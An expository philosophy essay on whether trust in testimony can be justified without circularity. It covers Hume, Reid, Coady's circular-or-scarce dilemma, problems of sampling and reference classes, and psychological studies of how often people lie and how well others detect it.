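# The circularity problem in checking whether testimony is reliable

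## What does it mean to justify trust in what others say?

The epistemology of testimony is the study of when and why people are justified in believing what others tell them. In a standard example, a traveller lost in an unfamiliar city asks a stranger the way to the station, and the stranger tells her to turn left at the bridge. She does so, as almost anyone would, and she seems to do nothing wrong. Yet she has no evidence that this particular stranger is reliable, as Shogenji (2006) observes of a similar case in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*. What reason does she have to believe the answer?

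In this literature, testimony is any statement, spoken or written, in court or out of it, that presents something as true and that someone offers to others as information. A railway timetable qualifies, and so does a passer-by's answer to a traveller's question. Some philosophers prefer a narrower sense. C. A. J. Coady, whose book *Testimony* (1992) did much to revive the subject, required that the statement really be evidence for what it states and that the speaker have the competence or authority to state it truly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a counterexample in which a speaker known to be hopeless on the matter announces that human beings spontaneously combust all the time. He has surely testified, though badly. The broad sense also suits the question of reliability better. If incompetent statements did not count as testimony,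 part of testimony's reliability would come from the definition, and the traveller would still have to find out whether what she had heard was testimony.

To call a belief justified is to judge that the believer has adequate support for it or is entitled to it. Justification differs from truth. A traveller who chooses a turn by tossing a coin may reach the station with no justification for her belief about the route. If she asks a careful local instead, her belief may be justified but false because a bridge closed that morning. A defeater is a reason for doubt that removes the support a belief would otherwise have. If a second passer-by points the other way, the traveller has a defeater, but she no longer has one if she learns that he misheard her question. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when people expect gravity to operate tomorrow because it always has.

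Following directions to the station is an obvious case of depending on testimony, and *The Epistemology of Testimony* (Lipton 1998) lists less obvious ones. People know their own birthdays, and who their biological parents are, only with the help of others. Hardly anyone has established alone that the earth is round or that people think with their brains. A scientist takes most theories on the word of colleagues, and most of the data too, since she did not run those experiments. In the experiments she does run, she trusts the labels on the chemicals. In *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, Faulkner (1998) adds that he knows a great current crosses the Atlantic from the Gulf of Mexico to north-west Europe, though he has never seen its whole course, and that there were two World Wars, though he remembers neither. Treating all this as mere opinion would require a drastic change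 in what "know" means.

For that reason Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, treats it as a constraint on any theory that people can gain knowledge from what others tell them. The theory then has to explain how a hearer, who must decide whether to believe the speaker, gets from "she said that the station is to the left" to "the station is to the left". Fricker describes two ways. The hearer may infer the conclusion by ordinary reasoning from evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, or may have a special right to trust that does not depend on such evidence. Fricker stresses that evidence of trustworthiness has to concern the speaker herself. A traveller who already knows where the station is can work out that a passer-by spoke truly, but she is then using her knowledge of the station to judge the passer-by, and the answer has taught her nothing about where the station is.

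### Hume's argument from experience

The route of inference goes back to David Hume, in *Of Miracles*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume's target there was reports of miracles, and what he wrote about testimony in general fills only a few paragraphs. He held that nothing in a report, taken by itself, reveals a connection with the fact it describes. People give credit to witnesses and historians only because they are "accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality. For the traveller, the argument comes to this:

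1. Reports have no connection with facts that anyone could discover by thought alone. Only experience of the two going together permits an inference from one to the other.
2. The traveller has compared many past reports with the facts, and the two have usually agreed.
3. Things that have usually gone together in observed cases will probably go together in a new case.
4. The passer-by has now reported that the station is to the left.
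5. Therefore the station is probably to the left.

The traveller hears step 4 for herself, and steps 1 and 3 are general claims about how people learn from experience, so the argument depends mainly on step 2. Coady and others argue that nobody can supply enough evidence for step 2 without relying on further testimony, which would make the argument circular.

The probability of the conclusion depends on the record. Hume wanted belief proportioned to evidence. In his example, a hundred instances on one side and fifty on the other give only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one give a fairly strong assurance. If the traveller's past informants had sent her the right way 100 times in 150, she should follow the new directions but check the street signs as she goes. The record also differs from one kind of report to another. Faulkner sets out the reasoning on this model: this report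 is of a certain type, experience has shown reports of that type to be credible, so this report is credible. His example is that people trust doctors more than apothecaries.

Hume's list of what weakens testimony resembles a list of defeaters. Witnesses may contradict one another, be few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too strongly. The content of the testimony matters too. Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost had reasoned justly, because nothing in the prince's experience resembled water turning solid, so he needed very strong testimony to believe it. A hearer therefore has to weigh two bodies of experience, one about speakers and one about the sort of thing they describe. Directions to the station describe something ordinary, so the hearer's experience gives little reason to doubt them.

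Hume appealed not only to the record of true reports but also to what experience teaches about people, including that their memories are tolerably good, that they usually incline to truth, and that they feel shame when caught in a falsehood. Scholars disagree about how much this matters, as part of a dispute over whether Hume held the view now named after him. Faulkner accepts that Hume traced justified trust to sources other than testimony, but argues that knowledge of human nature justifies it, rather than a tally of past reports sorted by type. Michael Welbourne goes further and reads Hume as holding that hearers simply accept what they are told unless experience makes them suspicious. O'Brien once read Hume in the standard way, but in *Humeanism and the Epistemology of Testimony* also finds default trust in Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. The five steps above deserve an answer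 whether or not Hume held them.

### Reid's two principles

Thomas Reid thought that people trust testimony from the start and that experience later limits this trust. He set this out in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), an attack on Hume's scepticism that Sneath reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid* (1892). Reid traced reliance on testimony to two complementary principles that he took to be part of human nature. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth and to use words to convey what one really thinks. Reid held that people need a motive to lie but not to tell the truth, and that even the greatest liars speak truth a hundred times for each lie. The principle of credulity, a word that did not yet imply foolishness, is a disposition to rely on the veracity of others and believe what they say.

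Reid asked his readers to imagine hearers with no inclination to believe what others say. Such hearers would accept no statement until they had examined it, and most of them would not find reasons to believe "the thousandth part" of what people told them. Children without this inclination could learn nothing. A promise of honesty would not help, because anyone who relies on it already trusts the speaker's words. Reid also pointed out that trust is strongest in childhood and that experience restrains it. If trust grew out of reasoning and experience, as the opposing view holds, it should increase along with them, and the oldest and shrewdest people should be the most trusting.

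Reid's observations of children are good evidence about where trust comes from, but they bear less directly on the five-step argument, which concerns what makes trust reasonable. Hume called credulity a universal weakness in the *Treatise*, so he could have accepted everything Reid observed and still asked whether children ought to believe what they hear. Reid needs to get from the fact that people trust others to the claim that it is reasonable to do so. He appeals to the fit between the two principles. Because speakers are inclined to tell the truth, hearers who are inclined to believe them will mostly end up believing truths. He credited this fit to a benevolent Author of Nature, and later defenders of default trust have had to look for other grounds.

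According to O'Brien, experience of speakers is what justifies believing them on the standard reading of Hume, whereas for Reid it can only take away a justification that was there from the start. This is nearly right, but Reid also allowed that the number and disinterestedness of witnesses, and the unlikelihood of collusion, may give testimony far more strength than its natural authority does. He further held that our expectation that nature will go on as before is, like trust, an instinct and not a product of reasoning. This is a bigger problem for Hume's side than the observations about children are. If Reid is right, step 3 of the inductive argument has no better source than trust itself, an idea that modern defences of default trust develop.

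### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

The names for the two positions come from a 1973 article by Coady. Reductionism is the view that trust in testimony is justified only by reasons from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionism is the view that a hearer may believe testimony without such reasons, unless there is a reason for doubt, so "someone told me so" can be a complete defence of a belief. Fricker calls this a presumptive right to trust, and she warns against confusing it with the claim that most speakers tell the truth. A hearer who uses that claim as evidence that the passer-by is right is reasoning as a reductionist would.

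Reductionists and anti-reductionists agree that a hearer should not go on believing a speaker despite an unanswered reason for doubt. If the passer-by can hardly stand, the traveller should ask someone else. They disagree about the hearer who has no reason for either doubt or trust. Reductionists think it gullible to believe the speaker in that position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with a random blogger on an arbitrary website, about whom the reader knows nothing good or bad. Anti-reductionists point to three-year-olds, who have not lived long enough to check their parents' record and yet seem to learn from them. Fricker has elsewhere proposed a compromise that requires reasons from adults but not from young children. In *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, Smith (2023) has argued that people cannot help basing testimonial beliefs partly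 on a background of memories, concepts and other beliefs, so a speaker's word is never the only basis. He takes this as a strong reason to modify or abandon anti-reductionism.

Reductionists disagree about how much the evidence must cover. Global reductionism requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionism requires evidence about this speaker on this occasion. Suppose a friend says that he has got a puppy. A global reductionist would want the hearer to reason from the premise that most people say true things, and a local reductionist from the premise that this friend usually tells the truth about things like new pets. Fricker defends the local form, arguing that a hearer can have good evidence about one speaker without first proving that most assertions are true.

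The case of the lost traveller seems to favour the global form. She knows nothing of the passer-by's history, but, as Shogenji replies on the reductionist's behalf, she remembers many other people whose statements turned out true. The local reductionist can point to Faulkner's example of a tourist who asks a passer-by the way to a cathedral. He notices that she seems at home in the streets, is in no hurry, repeats the directions and parts from him with a smile. These details may be evidence about this speaker on this occasion. But an unhurried manner and a smile are signs of reliability only to someone who has learned that they usually accompany correct directions. The tourist must have learned that from other people he has met, so the local reason, in this case at least, draws on a wider record.

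### The ground rules

Shogenji takes for granted the soundness of perception and memory, along with the standard rules of deductive and probabilistic inference, including induction. A reductionist who first had to prove that her eyes work would never get to the subject of testimony. The question is whether these assumptions can support trust in testimony, and doubts about them belong to a different inquiry. An anti-reductionist may well object that testimony should be taken for granted too.

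The task is made harder by another rule, that only the hearer's own perception and memory count as independent evidence. Without this restriction, reductionism would be too easy to defend. The passer-by has presumably seen the station, and if the traveller could cite the passer-by's eyesight as part of her own evidence, there would be nothing left to justify.

Shogenji is more lenient about what the hearer must do with her evidence. She need not have it in mind at the time, as long as she could recall it. She also need not be able to carry out the inference, provided that correct rules lead from what she has perceived and remembers to the conclusion that testimony is credible. So he sets out to show only that trust is justifiable, not that the hearer has justified it. Someone who holds that she must be able to work through the inference herself will want more, though Shogenji thinks the main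 objections to reductionism still apply either way.

Under these rules, the traveller may count as evidence every time she followed someone's directions and then saw the place herself. Her guidebook's assurance that people in this city are honest with strangers doesn't count, because it is also testimony.

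## Does checking testimony always lead back to more testimony?

The traveller can easily exclude the guidebook from her evidence, but it is harder to separate testimony from much of what she would call her own experience. Suppose that last year she followed a stranger's directions to a cathedral. She knew she had reached the right building because she read the sign outside, and the sign is testimony too. Coady used difficulties like this to object to Hume's argument, first in his 1973 article, *Testimony and Observation*, and then at greater length in chapter 4 of *Testimony*.

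### Two meanings of "experience"

The argument from experience depends on the premise that someone has compared many past reports with the facts, and that the two have usually agreed. Hume wrote of "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", and Coady asks whether "our observation" means everything that people have ever observed or only what a single hearer has observed for herself.

If the record includes everyone's checks, it is enormous. Sailors have compared charts with coastlines for centuries, and courts have caught many liars. But the traveller wasn't there and knows of these checks because other people spoke or wrote about them, so she can use them only if she already trusts testimony. This is epistemic circularity, which means supporting a source's reliability with premises that one accepts only by using that source.

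If the experience is her own, the circle disappears and so does most of the record. In a passage that Shogenji quotes, Coady calls it absurd to suppose that individuals have done "anything like the amount of field-work" that the argument requires. Many people have never seen a baby born. Hardly anyone has examined the circulation of the blood, or made the observations behind the belief that the lights in the sky are immensely distant bodies. The whole objection is a dilemma:

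1. The hearer's evidence that reports usually match the facts either includes what other people say they have observed or does not.
2. If it does, she is relying on testimony to show that testimony is reliable.
3. If it does not, she has too little evidence for a conclusion about testimony in general.
4. Either way, experience has not given her the justification that Hume's argument promised.

Nobody can dispute the first line, so a defender of Hume has to attack the second or the third. Shogenji calls this argument the circular-or-scarce objection. He suspects that his opponents exaggerate the scarcity, but he mainly attacks the second line, arguing that a hearer can use testimony in a test without presuming that it is true.

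Lipton concedes that Hume mixed up the two kinds of experience. Hume says that a dead man's return to life would be a miracle because nobody has observed it "in any age or country", but no single person could have observed every age and country. Lipton's explanation is that once people accept testimony, they treat the information as if they had seen it themselves. *Is Hume really a reductivist?* argues instead that Coady misrepresents Hume, who had no theory of testimony. Even if that is right, anyone who does offer the argument from experience still faces the dilemma.

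George Campbell, a Scottish minister, picked out the same sentence about ages and countries two centuries earlier, in *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762). He distinguished personal experience, which consists of the conclusions someone draws from facts he remembers, from derived experience, which comes to him through testimony. Campbell wrote that if Hume meant derived experience, his argument contained a "circle in causes". If Hume meant personal experience, nobody ought to believe a report of anything unlike what he has already seen. Coady (1994), in *Testimony, Observation and "Autonomous Knowledge"*, credits Campbell with the ambiguity and the circle, though Coady did not know the essay when he wrote his original article. He thinks Campbell handled the circle well but left the objection about personal experience undeveloped. That seems fair, since Campbell mainly objects that relying on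 personal experience would stop people from believing in novelties such as ice in a hot country, whereas Coady argues that personal experience cannot support even the ordinary things they believe.

### Who checks the checkers?

Alice tells a traveller that the museum opens at nine. The traveller knows nothing about Alice, so she asks Bill, who says that Alice is always right about such things. Carly then vouches for Bill. If Alice vouches for Carly, the traveller is back where she began, and three swindlers could have told her the same things. If someone new vouches for Carly, he needs checking too, and there is no obvious last person. If the traveller stops at Carly, everything she believes about the other two depends on someone she has not checked.

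Campbell gives a good example of how naturally people check testimony against other testimony. A man who lives near a ferry has known the boat to cross safely two thousand times when a stranger tells him that it has just sunk. Campbell suggests that the man might disbelieve the stranger if a second stranger came from the river and said he saw the boat land, or if people who knew the first warned that he likes to alarm people with lies. Both checks rely on more testimony, and to avoid that the man would have to go to the river and look for himself. Campbell saw no harm in relying on testimony here, because he thought that trust in it comes before experience.

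The founders of modern science faced the same problem. Lipton discusses Steven Shapin's *A Social History of Truth* (1994), a study of the early Royal Society, whose motto means "on no man's word". According to Shapin, its members accepted the observations of technicians and servants when a gentleman vouched for them. Robert Boyle could vouch for his assistants to his colleagues, but Lipton points out that Boyle himself often had to accept their results without another gentleman to vouch for them. Members must also have learned who was a gentleman partly from people who were not gentlemen.

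Lipton constructs a defence of Hume in which the chain of checks ends in something the hearer has observed. The traveller first compares what her friends say with what she can observe. Once they have proved reliable, she also trusts their judgement about other people, including people she will never meet. Those people have acquaintances of their own, so her trust spreads outwards from a small number of personal checks. This does not look circular, since it starts with her own observations.

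Lipton calls the inference precarious, and there are two reasons to agree with him. First, a friend may be excellent at reporting what she has seen but poor at judging whom to believe. Lipton suggests keeping a separate record for each skill, but the second record would be hard to compile, because most of what a friend accepts from others concerns things that the traveller can't observe either. Second, the inference gets weaker as the chain of testimony gets longer. If each link had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, a chain of seven links would hold less than half the time.

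### A sunset, a census and a carton of milk

Checking a claim with eyes and instruments seems safer than asking other people. For example, a newspaper gives the time of tonight's sunset in a seaside town as 20:14. A reader watches from the beach and sees the sun disappear when her watch shows 20:14, so she concludes that the newspaper was right.

| Step in the check | What she relies on | Does it rest on testimony? |
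|---|---|---|
| Finding the right entry in the newspaper | A calendar for the date and a road sign for the name of the town | Yes |
| Reading "20:14" as a time of day | What she learned about hours, minutes and the 24-hour clock | Yes |
| Knowing what to watch for | A definition of sunset as the moment when the sun's upper edge disappears | Yes |
| Choosing a spot with a level horizon | Her view of the sea | No (inland she might need a map) |
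| Watching the sun go down | Her eyesight | No |
| Reading the watch | Her eyesight, and the time signal by which she set it | Partly |
| Comparing the two times | Her memory of the printed figure | No |

The steps that rest on testimony can change the result of the check. At middle latitudes, the sun takes about three minutes to sink through the horizon, so a reader who thought sunset began when the sun's lower edge touched the sea would wrongly conclude that the newspaper had made an error. The watch matters even more. If one company supplied both the time signal used to set the watch and the newspaper's figures, and forgot that the clocks had changed, the watch and the newspaper would both be an hour out but still agree.

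She can do without some of this testimony. If the newspaper says that the sun will set two minutes later tomorrow, she can time both sunsets and check the difference. Her watch must run evenly for this, but it doesn't have to be set to the correct time. With a sundial she wouldn't need the time signal at all, though she would need printed tables to convert sundial time into clock time. Each replacement takes more work, and testing the two-minute difference doesn't check the original figure of 20:14.

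A town's population is harder to check without relying on testimony. Suppose a sign at the boundary gives it as 8,412. The reader could count the houses herself, but to find out how many people live in them she would have to knock and ask. Census officials collect their figures in much the same way, from forms that householders fill in. The number on the sign therefore summarizes what several thousand people said about their own homes, and a recount would do the same. The reader also has to learn from someone where the town's boundary lies and how to count students who live there only in term.

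Now suppose that her brother says there is milk in the fridge. She opens the door, pours some and tastes it. She needs no clock, map or label to check what he said, and she relies on other people only for having taught her the word "milk". This is close to a pure direct check, in which a hearer compares a report with what she perceives or remembers and gets no help from other testimony. If her brother had said that the milk was pasteurised, she would have had to rely on the carton's label, which is more testimony.

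Physical evidence can depend on testimony in ways that are easy to miss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an acquaintance, Mary, says that Joan is in Arkansas, and a postcard from Joan then arrives from there. The postcard makes the hearer much less dependent on Mary, but Joan's message and the postmark are both testimony.

A hearer also relies on testimony to classify the reports she checks. On Faulkner's first model of Hume's argument, she must keep a record for each type of report, such as what doctors say. To do this she has to know who is a doctor, and she learns that from certificates, brass plates and other patients. Coady replies that settling for a record for "so-called experts" would not help. She would still need testimony to find out whether other people acknowledge them as experts or they simply awarded themselves the title.

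### Measuring how often people tell the truth

A team of researchers might be able to check what one person cannot, and psychologists have tried to measure how often people lie. According to Scientific American, Bella DePaulo found in the mid-1990s that volunteers from the community around the University of Virginia told an average of one lie a day and students told two. Other researchers got different averages, and *Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, 2010) lists estimates from 0.59 to 1.96 lies a day. Some of the variation comes from the method. George and Robb, who gave people handheld computers instead of paper diaries, found 0.59 lies a day when they counted only conversations of at least ten minutes, and 0.90 in a second study that lowered the minimum to five minutes. Each of their two studies had 25 participants.

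In the largest study of this kind, *Unpacking Variation in Lie Prevalence* (2021), Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan followed 632 people who kept a record of their lies for 91 days. They reported 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. About three-quarters of the participants consistently lied infrequently, while about 6% averaged more than six lies a day, according to HealthDay (2021), and told a large share of the total. Lies made up 7% of all communication, and the participants classed almost 90% of them as little white lies, so on these figures serious lies were less than 1% of what people said. About 58% of the variation in how often people lied came from stable differences between people, and 42% came from day-to-day changes within each person.

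The 7% figure is itself based on testimony. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so in most cases only the speaker knows that it was one, and the researchers had to rely on participants to report their own lies. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), where Levine teaches, was careful to write in its announcement that most people "report telling few or no lies on a given day". If the participants wrote down only half of their lies, the true share was 14%. Nothing in the diaries would reveal this, and the people who lied most were presumably not the most careful about recording it. The diaries would also leave out honest mistakes, such as sincerely giving tourists the wrong directions, because these are not lies.

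Surveys of newspaper accuracy do count mistakes, sometimes by asking the people who appear in published stories whether the stories are right. Suppose these people found errors in 60% of the stories. Nearly all the statements in those stories could still be true. If a typical story had thirty statements, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, about 60% of stories would contain at least one error although 97% of the statements were true. Here too the standard of correctness is testimony, because the survey compares what reporters wrote about events with what the people in the stories say about them. Those people are well placed to know, but some of them will have disliked how they came across, which may affect their answers.

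Researchers can avoid relying on confessions. They could ask a thousand people to roll a die in private, report the number and collect that many dollars. If 400 people reported a six, where a fair die would give about 167, the researchers would know that many had lied, but not which ones. This would be close to a direct check on a narrow sort of claim for the researchers, who heard the reports and tested the die. Everyone else would read about it in a journal, as they would the diary studies and newspaper surveys. A reader who cites any of these studies as evidence that people are mostly truthful is trusting both the participants and the researchers.

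### Human nature and the penalties for lying

Some reductionists respond that nobody needs a record of past reports, because general knowledge of people is enough. Faulkner finds this idea in Hume. People who say false things tend to lose their reputation, and most people want to keep theirs, so most have a reason to tell the truth. This reasoning seems strongest for experts, who have the most to lose. Shogenji, himself a reductionist, thinks it runs into the same dilemma. If the hearer learned from other people that society punishes false statements, her justification is circular, and if she relies on what she has seen herself, her evidence is thin.

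So much of this knowledge comes from others because a reputation is largely a matter of what people say about someone. To observe that a liar lost his reputation, the traveller would have to know that he had lied and then hear others speak badly of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that gossip columnists would probably lose their jobs if the parts of their reports that readers can easily verify were not mostly accurate. But readers usually verify a column by checking it against another report. Penalties also fall only on people who get caught. A hearer who has seen ten liars exposed does not know how many others escaped, so she cannot judge how well the penalties work. Even in science, where rivals have strong motives to find mistakes, the Encyclopedia quotes an overview that found "no reliable data" on how common misconduct is, though its author thought the serious kinds rare.

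The traveller has one piece of evidence about human nature that does not come from anyone else. She knows that she usually says what she believes and that lying makes her uncomfortable. Since others resemble her in so many ways, she might infer that they resemble her in this way too. Coady mentions that Bertrand Russell tried to justify testimony by a principle of analogy. Such an inference escapes the circle, but it starts from a sample of one person. The diary study suggests that this could badly mislead her, since someone from the honest three-quarters would have no idea that the 6% existed. Her own honesty also gives her no evidence about competence, such as whether strangers know where the station is.

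### A missing support

If the objection is sound, hearers cannot support their trust with a personal record, free of other people's word, that is large enough to show that testimony in general is reliable. They lack such a record because of how they live. Lipton can imagine a community of people so cautious, or so good at observing things for themselves, that they could justify every report they accepted without relying on another. Coady went further and concluded that testimony, like perception, is a basic source of knowledge that needs no such justification. Lipton finds this too quick. Counting past successes is a primitive form of induction that he thinks describes almost none of people's reasoning, and a better account of induction might also cover testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions the ban on using past testimony as evidence and raises the question of whether an equally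 strict rule would leave perception any better off.

The passer-by's directions are just as likely to be right whether or not the traveller can justify her belief in them. The dilemma would also trouble a sceptic who set out to prove that testimony is mostly false. She could not prove it from the few reports she had checked alone, and if she used published research, she would be trusting the people who published it. A review of Coady's *Testimony* notes that the book has a chapter on psychologists who rely on testimony when they claim to prove it unreliable. Unlike the reductionist, though, the sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that testimony is reliable. If she then found reliable-seeming testimony that it isn't, she would at least show that the assumption undermines itself. The lying studies do not provide such testimony, since the people in them mostly said that they had told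 the truth.

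## How many reports can one person check, and what do they represent?

Suppose the traveller accepts the terms of the dilemma and uses only reports she has checked for herself. She can't count the sign outside the cathedral, but she can count the report of milk in the fridge, her friend's report of rain, and the stranger's directions to a river that she then saw. Critics say that this record is too small to support a conclusion about testimony in general. Michaelian (2008), in *Testimony as a Natural Kind*, calls this the objection from the "too-narrow induction base". The induction base is the set of checked reports from which someone draws a conclusion about other reports. He thinks the objection is enough to defeat Hume's argument and knows of no way to challenge it. But "narrow" could mean that the checks are too few or that they are unrepresentative. She can fix the first problem by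 making more checks, but more checks of the same kind won't fix the second.

### How many checks are enough?

She can estimate the error rate fairly well from a few hundred checks, as long as they are a random sample, meaning that every report she has heard had the same chance of being checked. Suppose she checks 300 reports and finds no errors. If 1% of all the reports were false, the chance of picking 300 true ones would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower if the error rate were higher. She can therefore put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If she checks 100 reports and finds 95 right, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all reports that are right is roughly 89% to 98%. Even 30 checks without an error would put the error rate below about 10% with the same confidence.

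The number of reports the traveller has heard in her life hardly affects how many she needs to check. Pollsters question about a thousand people whether a country has five million inhabitants or three hundred million, because their precision depends on the size of the sample and very little on the size of the population. At one check a day, she would have her 300 in ten months. Coady and Michaelian are right that this would be a minuscule share of what she believes, but it can still be a big enough sample.

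### What a person gets to check

Nobody checks reports at random, though. A hearer checks reports about nearby or recent things that she can settle by looking, such as what is in the fridge, and not reports about the fourteenth century. In his doctoral thesis, *Conspiracies and Lyes*, Faulkner (1998) imagines someone trying to check a wider range of reports. He would need a trawler to confirm that box jellyfish are rare in the Atlantic, and a long stay in the Sudan to confirm that the Nuer have 54 adjectives for cattle. He would also need expertise. Someone who can't recognise box jellyfish can't count them, and a patient whose doctor diagnoses a compressed nerve in his forearm would need medical training to tell whether she was right.

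These limits matter because the reports she can check are probably true more often than the rest. They concern simple things, which people seldom get wrong. False ones are also easy to expose. A brother who says there is milk in the fridge knows that his sister is about to open the door, whereas a man describing his adventures abroad twenty years ago runs no such risk of being caught.

Suppose someone has heard 10,000 reports but can check only 2,000 of them. Of those 2,000, 99% are true, compared with 80% of the other 8,000, so about 84% of all the reports are true. If she checks 300 of the reports she can check, she will find about 297 true and estimate that between 97% and nearly 100% of all the reports are true. Checking another 1,000 from the same group would make her more confident in this wrong estimate.

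Faulkner borrows a comparison from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Suppose every lobster anyone had seen was red, but only because someone had boiled it. Someone who knew this should not expect a live lobster to be red. Similarly, if the reports in the hearer's record were true only because the speakers expected her to check, she should not expect true reports from speakers who know she can't.

The bias can also run the other way. People tend to check when they have doubts, so a record may contain a higher proportion of errors than testimony in general. It may also come mostly from a few speakers, and a hundred reports from one brother, though good evidence about him, are poor evidence about strangers. She could correct for these biases if she knew their size, but to measure them she would have to check the reports that she can't check. Without further reason to think the reports she has checked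 and those she hasn't are alike, her record supports a conclusion only about reports of the sort she has checked.

### One rate or many?

Even a fair sample of reports might not help a hearer much. Fricker calls testimony a "rag-bag" category because its accuracy depends on the topic and on how well placed the speaker is to know about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a hearer's friends are very reliable about what music they like but less reliable about politics. Suppose that nine reports in ten concern everyday matters and are true 99% of the time, while the tenth concerns politics or money and is true 59% of the time. The average is 95%, so a hearer who relied on it would be slightly too suspicious of reports about everyday matters and much too trusting of reports about politics or money.

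A hearer could keep a separate record for each kind of report. She would then judge a new report by how often reports in the same group, called its reference class, have been true. But every report belongs to many reference classes. Coady's example was the report that there is a sick lion in Taronga Park Zoo, which could be a medical report, a geographical one, or simply a report that something exists. A hearer may have checked plenty of reports that something exists and hardly any medical ones, so whether she has good reason to believe the report seems to depend on how she classifies it.

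Faulkner thinks the person checking reports can manage this. She can record each checked report under every class that fits, so no arbitrary choice affects the rates. When she judges a new report, she should use the narrowest class for which she has figures, a rule Faulkner takes from Hans Reichenbach and John Pollock. A rate for reports about animals' health is better than a rate for health reports in general. She should ignore distinctions that make no difference to truth, such as whether the report contains the word "sick". But the lion report is both an animal health report and a zoo report, and neither class is narrower than the other. If she has found 95% of the first kind true and only 70% of the second, Faulkner thinks she may believe the lion report only if both figures are high enough to justify belief.

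She could avoid the conflict by using a narrower class than either, such as reports about the health of zoo animals, but she has probably never checked one. The same difficulty arises in more familiar cases. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the rash on her arm is a reaction to her washing powder, and the patient has kept an unrealistically neat record of every report she has checked.

| Reference class | Reports checked | Found true | 95% range for the true rate |
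|---|---|---|---|
| Everything people have told her | 400 | 380 (95%) | 92% to 97% |
| What doctors have told her | 40 | 36 (90%) | 77% to 96% |
| What this doctor has told her | 10 | 9 (90%) | 60% to 98% |
| What this doctor has told her about rashes | 2 | 2 (100%) | 34% to 100% |

(The ranges come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, and treat each set of checks as a random sample.) The figure for everything people have told the patient is precise, but most of those 400 reports were about milk, rain and buses. The two reports about rashes are the right kind, but a doctor who was wrong about rashes more often than not could easily have got both right. A narrower class contains reports more like the new one, but fewer of them. She can use statistics to calculate how wide each range is, but she needs to know something about doctors and rashes to decide which range to use.

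Faulkner describes a way to make up for missing checks by drawing on a broader class of reports. A patient can't check an orthopaedist's diagnoses, but he can read the certificate on the wall, in which an examiner vouches for the orthopaedist's knowledge. The patient has sat many exams and later learned that the examiners had marked his answers correctly. He therefore trusts the examiner, and through the examiner he trusts the diagnosis. This works only if examiners in orthopaedics are about as reliable as the ones who marked his school arithmetic, and he hasn't checked whether they are.

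### Judging the speaker instead of the record

Fricker's local reductionism makes much of this record-keeping unnecessary. Her hearer wants to know whether this speaker is trustworthy about this particular matter. That requires the speaker to be sincere and competent, meaning that if she sincerely says something about the matter, it is true. A good record is some evidence of both, but Fricker thinks the hearer can get better evidence by trying to work out why the speaker said what she did, using ordinary knowledge of what people want, notice and remember. A speaker's overall record can mislead, since a man who is wrong about most things can still be right about what he had for breakfast, and a normally careful friend may be unreliable about her own divorce.

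Fricker thinks hearers must stay alert for signs of dishonesty or error, but they need not investigate everyone they meet. They often monitor speakers without being conscious of it, and "she seemed perfectly normal" can be an adequate defence of a belief. If no such signs appear, they may take the speaker to be sincere, and competent about everyday matters such as her own name, where she works and what is on the table in front of her. On harder subjects, they need to know something about her abilities.

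This answers the rag-bag problem well, because the hearer no longer needs one rate for all testimony, but it does not solve the dilemma. If the hearer had to show from her own checks that people are nearly always right about where they work, she would again be relying on a sample of reports about whatever is near and simple. Fricker accepts this. She thinks looking for wholly independent support for testimony in general is hopeless, and also unnecessary, because hearers may rely on the common-sense picture of the world they already have, even though they acquired it partly by simple trust. So to avoid the dilemma, she has to drop the rule that only the hearer's own perception and memory count as evidence.

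Other critics think local reductionism is still too demanding. The lost traveller knows almost nothing about the passer-by, yet it seems reasonable for her to believe his directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kenyon (2013) replies that such a hearer can still draw on other information about the context, as Faulkner's tourist did when he noticed that the passer-by seemed familiar with the streets. This reply covers many cases. Fricker says it is clearly false that hearers always have evidence for trusting a speaker, and she holds that they should not believe the speaker when they have none.

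### Can people tell when someone is lying?

Psychologists have tested Fricker's assumption that few people are expert deceivers, so a speaker's manner very frequently betrays insincerity. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, fewer than they would have caught by guessing. Manner was a particularly poor guide, since people who watched the speakers without hearing them scored 50.5%, while people who heard them without seeing them scored 53%.

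Later work has found few exceptions. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports the same average across hundreds of studies and finds that individuals barely differ in this ability. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a follow-up by Bond and DePaulo in which the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than guessing would produce among so many people. Experience does not seem to help. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no better than anyone else, and that people's confidence had no significant relation to their accuracy.

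Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concludes that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. A rough calculation supports him. If 7% of statements are lies, as in the diary study described earlier, then 930 of every 1,000 are honest. Hearers with the average laboratory scores would accept about 567 of the honest statements and reject about 363. They would also accept about 37 of the 70 lies. About 94% of the statements they accepted would then be honest, compared with 93% if they had accepted everything.

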